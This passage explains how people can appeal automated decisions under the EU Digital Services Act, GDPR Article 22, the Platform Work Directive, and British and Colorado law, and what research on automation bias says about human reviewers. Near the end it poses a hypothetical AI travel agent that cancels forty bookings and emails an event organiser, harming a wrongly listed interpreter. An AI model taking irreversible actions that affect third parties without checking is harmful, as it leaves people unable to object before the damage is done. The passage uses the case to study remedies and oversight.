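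Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a user whose post was removed complain to the platform for free. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint, but may not rely on software alone. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so appeals under the DSA include attempts to get other people's posts removed.

Under Article 21, the potter can choose an outside body that a national regulator has certified. There were eleven such bodies in September 2026, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. The body generally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in exceptional cases. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

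A user can also go to court, and the DSA does not require her to finish the other procedures first. She therefore keeps her right to sue if she misses a complaint deadline, whereas an American prisoner can lose it. But a lawsuit is too expensive for most disputes over a post, so for many users the outside body is the last realistic step.

### Fifty million reversals

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). No tribunal or ombudsman could correct that many decisions in that time, so internal review is the only practical remedy for most mistakes on this scale, even though the platforms are judging their own decisions.

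HateAid, a German organisation that supports people targeted by online abuse, had much less success. For *Rights without reach* (2025), its staff reported 301 posts and comments on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X that its lawyers considered very likely illegal, for example as incitement to hatred. They then filed 134 internal complaints about refusals to remove this content. The success rate of these complaints was 24% in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025.

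The Commission's 30% mostly reflects people who wanted a platform to lift a restriction on their own posts or accounts, while HateAid wanted platforms to take down someone else's. Success rates for these two kinds of complaint can move in opposite directions. If a platform becomes more tolerant of insults, its reviewers will restore more posts and remove fewer. Meta, which owns Instagram, relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, and HateAid's success rate at Instagram fell from 33% to zero. HateAid points out that a change in a company's rules should not affect illegal content.

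HateAid chose its cases by hand and does not present them as representative. Its lawyers may also have misjudged some of them, since no court had ruled on most of the content. But the results show that a high reversal rate for people whose posts were removed is weak evidence of how a platform treats people whose abusers' posts stay up.

HateAid also doubts that humans decide every complaint. In 2024, TikTok answered 76% of its complaints after exactly 30 minutes. X answered 88% within an hour. However, X's report describes human oversight of all complaints. A platform might also release its employees' decisions in batches, which would explain the regular intervals. The timing gives a regulator good reason to ask for the case records, but it doesn't prove that TikTok or X broke the rule against purely automated decisions.

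Some users never reach a reviewer. YouTube gave HateAid no way to make an internal complaint about reported comments. TikTok's acknowledgements had no reference number, so users with several open reports could not tell which one each was for. On Facebook, reporting a threat as a breach of the platform's own rules took five clicks, but reporting it as illegal took at least 15. Only the longer route is certain to give the user the DSA's rights to a prompt decision and information about appeals.

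### What the platforms reported for late 2025

Platforms used to publish their figures in different formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes the common template that replaced them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the first results from "very large" platforms, which about a tenth of the EU's population visits every month. In the second half of 2025, these platforms reversed their decisions in response to 17.7 million of 45.3 million internal complaints (39.1%).

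That does not mean users' chances improved from 30%. The new figure leaves out 17.8 million complaints about Google Search, for which Google published no outcomes. If all of those had failed, the rate would have been 28%. The average also hides enormous differences between services:

| Service | Internal complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
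| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Shopping and SHEIN reversed about nine in ten decisions that users challenged. Some sellers may have corrected a faulty listing before they complained, in which case the first decision was right. Otherwise, these companies are removing large numbers of legitimate products and relying on sellers to object, much as Concentrix relied on British tax credit claimants. YouTube's low rate is just as hard to interpret, and the template includes nothing that would explain it.

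Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a time. Platforms imposed 1.65 million of these suspensions in the half-year. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, about one for every five complaints it received. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions on people who sent unfounded reports about other users' content.

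A limit on repeat complaints is reasonable, especially now that AI can write them in seconds, and it is fairer than a fee because it doesn't affect first-time complainants. The danger is that the platform decides which complaints are unfounded. If its reviewers are careless, they will reject good complaints from a user with many restricted videos, then use those rejections to justify ignoring the next one. Someone outside YouTube ought to check a sample of the 1.52 million suspensions, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether YouTube is stopping spam or silencing its most persistent critics.

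Very few users take a rejected complaint to an outside body. The same platforms reported 14,989 outside disputes in those six months, about one for every 1,800 internal complaints they rejected. British customers whose bank rejects their complaint go to the ombudsman far more often. Some of this gap is harmless, because bank disputes usually involve money, while many people whose photograph is removed will just post a different one. But many users don't know the outside bodies exist. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that one of these bodies received 128 disputes from individuals on the day it published its annual figures, more than on any other day.

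### Appeals Centre Europe and the missing posts

That body is the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a review body that Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

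The potter would fill in a short form on the Centre's website. If her case is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the photograph and checks the platform's decision against its rules, taking human rights into account. The Centre does not decide whether content is illegal. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without seeing the disputed content.

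Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year, of which 12,400 were eligible. The Centre made about 10,200 decisions and took 65 days on average:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

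Users therefore won 88% of all decisions on paper. Where reviewers saw the content, the platform lost 59% of the time. Neither figure tells the potter much about her own chances, because the Centre rarely gets to review a suspended account:

| Dispute | Eligible cases | Reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
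| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

The 59% comes mostly from disputes over posts that platforms had left up, more than 1,000 of which were brought by three campaign organisations. These organisations won 68% of their cases, perhaps because they know the rules and choose their examples carefully. If the Centre had reviewed each type of dispute in proportion to its share of eligible cases, and the success rates had stayed the same, platforms would have lost about 49% of the time.

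Even the 35% figure may not hold for suspended accounts that nobody reviewed. Platforms might send reviewers the content more readily when the violation is obvious, which would make the reviewed appeals unusually weak. One Dutch user, for instance, lost an appeal against TikTok over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's home. In a Romanian user's case, reviewers found that the post behind the suspension was not hate speech, and TikTok carried out their recommendation.

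More recent figures have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, with platforms losing 74% of the nearly 5,000 cases in which reviewers saw the content. Scams had become the largest group of eligible cases, and platforms lost 86% of disputes over reported scams they had left online. The rise from 59% to 74% may reflect a different mix of cases rather than worse decisions by the platforms.

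### Why platforms don't send the content

The Centre usually asks the platform for the last post that counted against a suspended account. Some platforms say they can't find it, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. Others send only the short biography from the user's profile, which is useless for judging a post. Some platforms argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the Centre disagrees.

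Some of this probably has a technical cause. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision from start to finish and compiling an account's history. A suspension may follow several posts over many months, and the platform may have deleted them. But a company that can suspend an account for a post ought to be able to keep a copy for the appeal. Saving the post, the rule and the account's earlier violations when the software acts would be far easier than searching for them half a year later.

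The potter may not know which violation to contest either. Meta has separate systems for "egregious" violations, which can end an account at once, and "severe" ones, which count as strikes. In 2026, the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* criticised the distinction as unclear and often contradictory.

YouTube based its early refusals on privacy. According to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025), a spokesperson said the Centre lacked the necessary safeguards and that YouTube would not provide user data without an agreement that complied with European privacy law. The objection was fair, because a disputed video or comment can contain personal information about people uninvolved in the appeal. But the delay harmed users, since the Centre decided only 29 of the first 343 eligible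 YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first content for review. YouTube still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments. Regulators could have avoided much of this argument by settling a standard agreement before the dispute bodies opened.

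The limits of Article 21 are unclear to the dispute bodies as well. User Rights, a body in Berlin, had received 8,749 cases by its 2025 report and declared 4,281 of them inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the article. Hungary's dispute body rejects cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hacking attack because it sees no decision that the user could challenge, though the user might reasonably consider the suspension a decision.

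### What a win is worth

A default decision gives the potter almost nothing to use against the platform. The reviewers never saw her photograph, so they cannot explain why it complies with the nudity rules. The platform can ignore the recommendation and truthfully say that nobody has found a mistake in its decision. Her win would not be much use in court either, whereas a reasoned decision might at least help her judge whether a lawsuit was worth the cost.

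In an ordinary lawsuit, a defendant who doesn't respond risks a default judgment that the court will enforce. A platform that sends nothing in an Article 21 dispute also loses by default, but it can ignore the decision. It may even prefer a default to a reasoned decision against it, which could reveal a fault in its rules or software. Nobody has shown that platforms withhold content for this reason, but the DSA gives them little incentive to send it.

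Even after a full review, platforms often fail to act. The Centre had sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. There may be others, because the Centre does not receive consistent information. In one case where the result was easy to check, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about a picture that Facebook had removed although it met the nudity rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

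User Rights collects this information more systematically and uses two measures of effectiveness. The institutional measure counts cases where the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should, including cases the user lost, because the platform's original decision then stands. The complainant's measure counts only cases where the user got what they asked for, whether the platform conceded early or followed a decision in the user's favour.

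Suppose 100 users bring disputes. The platform immediately concedes 30 cases. The dispute body sides with the platform in 20 and with the user in the other 50, and the platform carries out 10 of those 50 decisions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | (30 + 20 + 10) ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Complainant's | (30 + 10) ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Implementation rate for decisions in the user's favour | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% |

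A platform could truthfully report any of the three figures. The last is the best test of whether it complies with decisions it disagrees with, but a user would want to know the 40% figure before filling in the form.

These are User Rights' results, as reported by Eder and colleagues:

| Platform | Institutional measure | Complainant's measure |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| Meta's platforms | about 13% | below 7% |

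On the institutional measure, the rate for all platforms was 64.9%. If both of Meta's figures cover the same cases, nearly half of its 13% consists of disputes the user lost. TikTok's figures show that a voluntary system can work when a company cooperates, but it does not help the potter if the company that suspended her refuses to cooperate.

User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of an appeal and invites the platform to reconsider. Platforms changed their decision at this point in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. This reconsideration is useful because it is part of the outside appeal, so users who get no concession don't have to apply again, unlike British benefit claimants after reconsideration.

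The choice of dispute body also matters. HateAid took 50 cases to four dispute bodies. User Rights found the content illegal in every case it closed, and platforms removed 73% of that content. An Austrian body decided one of its 14 cases, and a Maltese one decided none of its 11, although HateAid had waited more than ten months for some of them. The Austrian body says that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. Fifty cases from one organisation aren't enough to rank the bodies, but an ordinary user would have no easy way to know that one of them was much more likely to reach a decision.

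### Who pays and who reports

The outside bodies are free for users, and Sullivan and colleagues say the platform pays whether it wins or loses. They argue that the fees now reward bodies for handling many disputes instead of deciding them well. This is plausible, because a body that earns money from each case has a reason to attract users, and users will prefer one with a reputation for siding with them. A default decision also takes less work than a review. But there is no good evidence yet that fees have changed any results, and Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research.

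Paying bodies only when the user wins would be worse, because it would give them a direct interest in finding against platforms. A regulator could instead have other reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, and could withdraw certification from bodies whose work is poor. It could also set a lower fee for default decisions.

Nearly all of the published evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights report on their own work, and they need disputes to stay in operation. The article by Eder and colleagues is a joint work by staff at User Rights and Tremau, a company that sells moderation software. Platforms also compile their own figures, which do not always match other accounts. X reported receiving no outside disputes in a period when HateAid had brought two against it. One dispute body said it had forwarded its case to X during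 that period, and the other took more than five months to forward its case.

The DSA already requires platforms to publish how many decisions by out-of-court dispute settlement bodies they carry out. If platforms and these bodies gave each dispute the same reference number, a regulator could compare their records and find cases that one side had lost or left out. Users should also be told whether the platform has carried out the decision, so that someone who wins an appeal does not have to keep checking whether the post has come back.

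### Enforcement so far

The Commission supervises very large platforms, while national regulators handle most other enforcement. Users can complain to a regulator, but it will not necessarily decide their individual dispute. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports receiving more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, mostly about inadequate reasons for decisions and awkward reporting tools. The complaints led to 26 formal proceedings, according to PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer*. The regulator also passed 237 complaints to Ireland, where the largest platforms have their European headquarters.

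In October 2025, the European Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta. According to the American Society of International Law, the Commission was concerned about burdensome steps and "dark patterns", meaning designs that confuse or discourage people who want to report illegal content. Meta then offered to change its reporting tools and internal complaints system. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made these promises legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

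This could help many more people than the outside bodies do, because nearly all complaints stay inside the platform. It does not directly address Meta's failure to follow User Rights' decisions. The Commission issued its first penalty under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaches unrelated to individual appeals. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

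The Commission has so far dealt with out-of-court dispute settlement bodies mainly through discussion. It met platforms and national regulators in October 2026 about Article 21, and published an external study the following month. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarises the problems the study identified with eligibility, the exchange of information, fees, the implementation of decisions, and how platforms tell users about this route. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that in early December the Commission asked the public for evidence for a wider evaluation of the DSA.

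New dispute bodies are still opening. In September, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) began taking cases about content that users or platforms consider illegal, including account suspensions for that reason. More bodies will give users more choice, but they can't review a post if the platform refuses to send it.

The Commission could treat repeated silence as a breach of the duty to engage in good faith, without making every decision binding. It would first need to resolve the privacy rules and give platforms a fair chance to explain technical failures. Making every default binding would be riskier, because a platform that lost a file might have to restore a fraudster's account. A better rule would require the platform to restore the account after a default unless a senior employee certifies a specific danger and sends the evidence to the dispute body. The potter would get her account back,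 and the platform would have a reason to look for the photograph.

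## The right to human review in Europe and Colorado

The ban on deciding social media complaints by software alone is one instance of a wider European rule. The EU's data protection law limits which decisions banks, employers and taxi apps may leave to a computer. When a group of drivers sued, a Dutch court had to decide how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### Four closed Uber accounts

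Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Drivers for Ola, another taxi app, brought a linked case to get access to their data, including the "fraud probability scores" that Ola calculated for them.

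The Uber drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on the contract or on the person's agreement, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

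If an AI agent refuses the homeowner's burst-pipe claim on its own, her insurer needs one of the three exceptions and will normally have to offer her a human reviewer. If an employee actually makes the decision and only takes the agent's advice, the decision isn't "solely" automated, so Article 22 gives the homeowner no rights.

In 2021, a lower court sided with Uber. WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and the judge accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for three of the four drivers in April 2023. It found that the employees' part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the case.

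Uber instructed staff in its internal rules to consider facts besides the software's findings. But it could not show how the two employees had influenced the result, and had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had. There was also no sign that it had asked the three drivers for their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the judges accepted that a human had been involved in that decision.

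Two employees who read the same fraud report and never speak to the driver can easily agree with each other without checking anything. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers should record what they looked at and how often they disagree with the software.

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain which factors had led to the closures and roughly how much each had counted. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the judges found a complete refusal disproportionate. Six months later, a judge found that the only further information Uber had given two drivers was about the human review. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the penalty had been growing by €4,000 a day and would keep growing until Uber complied. A daily penalty is a sensible way to enforce a ruling because it makes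 delay increasingly expensive.

Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the ruling limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A company can therefore avoid explaining its software by involving a human just enough that the decision no longer counts as fully automated, even if the software largely determines it. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020.

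The EU's Court of Justice has since closed part of this gap. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a woman refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

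### An €825 million fine

In France, 171 drivers took the same complaint to a regulator, which led to an investigation of Uber. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over events from 2018 to 2022, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that software had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

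Uber has appealed. According to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent closures and its suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, and even a short one stops a driver's income from Uber. None of the fine goes to the drivers, but a digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

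### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives people who work through apps a more exact procedure than Article 22. It also covers decisions that software merely supports, so a platform can't escape it by adding a human. Ogletree, a law firm, sets out the main deadlines, which fit into this sequence:

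1. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
2. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
3. The worker can ask a contact person at the platform to explain the decision.
4. If the worker challenges it, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
5. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

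The last step is unusual and valuable. Australian law did not require the welfare department to stop averaging incomes when it lost an individual appeal, whereas a European platform that wrongly closes one account must also address the cause. The directive also protects staff who oversee the software from being dismissed or disciplined for overriding it. Patients in the American nH Predict lawsuits allege that insurers punished employees for departing from the software's estimates.

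The procedure has gaps. The platform reviews its own decision and does not have to reopen the account during the review. The directive also excludes "business users", whom another EU regulation protects with its own rules on reasons and complaints. Ogletree says instead that independent contractors have no right to reasons or review, which is not how the directive words the exception. Some self-employed drivers may be business users, and a driver who has just lost an account would find it hard to work out which law applies.

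EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

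The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has passed its own law. A driver in Berlin can still rely on Article 22, but cannot hold a platform to the two-week deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey in which nearly a third of platform workers in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, but it suggests that wrongful deactivations are common enough to need a quick procedure.

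### Britain's change of approach

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

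The British and EU rights are fairly similar for people who appeal, but differ more for people who don't. The EU rule requires a company to justify leaving decisions to software, which protects everyone subject to those decisions, while the British rule depends mostly on safeguards that people have to invoke themselves.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, but many businesses opposed the law as too burdensome. The state has replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the fields the new law covers: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, so a company can't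 avoid it by having an employee approve what the software recommends.

Suppose a landlord in Denver refuses to rent a flat to a nurse because screening software has confused her with a man who owes rent. The landlord must give her a plain-language description of the software's role within 30 days. She can ask for the data it used, have factual mistakes corrected, and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have suitable training and the power to override the result. They must consider the primary evidence, which here means checking who owes the rent, and must not simply default to the system's output.

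Colorado has good reason to give people both rights, since correction alone would not have helped the homeowner with the solar panels, whose meter readings were accurate.

The law requires a company to offer human review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". That may be least true of small disputes, where a careful reviewer can cost more than the amount at stake. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it gives the nurse no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking it to court, so a company could wait for a warning before it trains any reviewers. Some organisations are exempt as far as they comply with other laws.

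The attorney general has to decide what companies must disclose after a refusal, and published draft rules on 6 October 2026. Contestability's comment on the draft, *Making review rights usable* by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that telling a job applicant that an employer considered "employment information" isn't enough. An applicant who is told the real reason, such as that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, can check the record or dispute how the employer counted. Thornhill also wants companies to record what reviewers considered at the time, and to protect people from avoidable harm while they wait.

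Businesses have reasonable objections to these rules. A lender that explained exactly how it detects fraud would help the next fraudster, and a landlord cannot keep a flat empty for weeks whenever an applicant complains. The second problem is mostly about timing. If the landlord sends the reasons on the day of the refusal, the applicant can point out a mistake within hours, but after 30 days somebody else will be living in the flat. Thirty days is far too long for housing and jobs, though it may be acceptable for a refused insurance claim, which the insurer can still pay later.

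American federal agencies have a separate duty under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and can do so through their existing appeal procedures. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. An earlier memorandum, from the Biden administration, also required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision. The new minimum practices don't include this notice, so someone may have a right to appeal without knowing that AI was involved.

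### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

All of these laws assume that a competent human will notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that this assumption is mostly false. He concluded that people tend to follow the software's wrong advice and overrule its good advice, and that telling them to use their judgement does not fix this. He also argued that promising a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, and that the employee who signs the decision then gets the blame.

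Newer experiments support much of this. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between similarly qualified job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought poorly of the recommendations sometimes followed them.

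Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The second group's average includes the three cases without planted mistakes, so those doctors presumably scored considerably lower than 73.3% on the other three. The trial was small, but it suggests that a training requirement like Colorado's may not be enough.

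*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. In many offices, a reviewer handling an appeal can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a memo to reverse it. The experiment suggests that this difference alone will leave some errors uncorrected. An organisation could require a short written reason for either decision.

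These experiments tested people who made decisions with AI advice. An appeal reviewer, by contrast, knows that somebody disputes the result and usually has that person's objection. That should make the reviewer more alert, and platforms and insurers do reverse millions of decisions. Reviewers also defer to other humans. The Home Office's Manchester team often repeated an official's reasons for refusing a visa, with no AI involved. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how reviewers go wrong than of how often.

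Scepticism can also do harm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on that result when the humans were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when they were worse.

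Suppose a reviewer hearing appeals ignores the AI agent's conclusion and reaches the right answer in 90% of cases, whichever way the agent decided.

| Out of 1,000 appeals | If 400 refusals were wrong | If 50 refusals were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals she leaves standing | 40 | 5 |
| Correct refusals she reverses | 60 | 95 |
| Total mistakes after review | 100 | 100 |
| Total mistakes without review | 400 | 50 |

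The reviewer prevents many mistakes in the first example and adds to them in the second. Independent review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the agent is wrong in the appealed cases more often than the reviewer. If the reviewer adopted the agent's answer in half of the cases, the total in the first example would rise from 100 to 250.

But one kind of mistake is usually more serious than the other. Paying a weak €200 claim costs an insurer €200, while wrongly closing a driver's account can take away the driver's livelihood. In cases like the driver's, an organisation should accept quite a few mistaken reversals to correct one wrongful closure.

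### What makes a human review better

Reviewers need enough **time** to open the file. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine care. No doctor can judge a patient's case in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator could learn a lot about human involvement by asking how long reviewers spend on each case.

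**Independent evidence.** The Uber driver whose interview counted as human involvement could give the company information that its software did not have. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is true. For the burst-pipe claim, asking one question about the electricity readings would help more than having a second person read the same file.

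**Authority and experience.** The reviewer has to be able to reverse the decision without asking the team that runs the software and without harming her own performance record. Knowledge of the subject helps, but only partly. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast scans, with advice they believed came from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%.

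**Seeing the evidence before the AI's answer.** In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they were no slower. The method therefore makes reviewers more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It suits appeals against serious decisions, or against types of decision that the agent often gets wrong. After recording a provisional answer, the reviewer can read the agent's reasons and explain any remaining disagreement in the file.

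## Appeals when an AI agent has already acted

Even a careful review may come too late if an AI agent has already carried out its decision. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can still pay it later. But if an agent cancels a booking or writes to strangers, the company using it may be unable to undo the effects.

### One instruction, forty cancellations

In a hypothetical case, an engineering firm has booked flights and hotels for a trade fair in Lisbon. A manager tells the firm's AI travel agent to cancel the bookings of anyone who isn't going. The agent checks last month's attendance list and cancels forty bookings. One belongs to a freelance interpreter whom the firm hired last week. The agent sends the refund for her room and flight to the firm and emails the fair's organiser that she won't be there. The organiser, who had also hired her for the opening panel, gives that job to someone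 else.

She had no chance to object before any of this happened, and may first hear about it at the hotel reception. The manager gave one general instruction and the agent made forty decisions to carry it out, so no employee decided to cancel her trip.

It is also unclear whom she should complain to. The hotel and the airline did what the firm's agent requested. The company that sells the agent can blame the old list, and the manager can truthfully say he never asked anyone to cancel the interpreter. She has no account with the agent and cannot see its log. The firm should take her appeal, because it chose to use the agent and can call the hotel today. It can settle who was at fault with its suppliers afterwards.

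### What can be undone and what has to be paid for

| What the agent did | Can the firm reverse it? | What it may have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Took the refund | Yes | Nothing |
| Cancelled the room | Only while the hotel has one free | A dearer room elsewhere |
| Cancelled the flight | Only while there are seats | The difference in fare |
| Emailed the organiser | It can send a correction, but not unsend the email | Time spent explaining |
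| Caused her to lose the panel job | Only if the organiser agrees | Her fee, and perhaps future work |

Most of these answers get worse with time. The firm can probably restore everything if it hears from her within the hour, but after the fair it can only pay her. An appeal against an agent's action therefore needs an urgent part that stops further damage and a slower part that works out compensation.

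A short delay before the agent acts can help, but only if the people affected know what it plans to do. Suppose the agent makes 500 cancellations a year and 10 are wrong. Each wrong one costs €1,000 to put right, or €50 if somebody objects within a day. Holding every cancellation for a day costs €3 each in higher charges. If the agent notifies everyone and people object to five of the wrong ones in time, the yearly cost falls from €10,000 to €6,750 (5 × €50 + 5 × €1,000 + 500 × €3). If it notifies nobody and nobody notices, the cost rises to €11,500.

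The firm could also make the agent ask for approval. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that people who have to approve every step soon approve out of habit. They would put the check just before an action that is serious and hard to reverse, and show exactly what the action would do. A manager who sees only "Cancel 40 bookings?" will probably click yes, but he has a fair chance of catching the mistake if he sees a list of the bookings that marks the interpreter as hired after the attendance list was made.

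### What published work on agents leaves out

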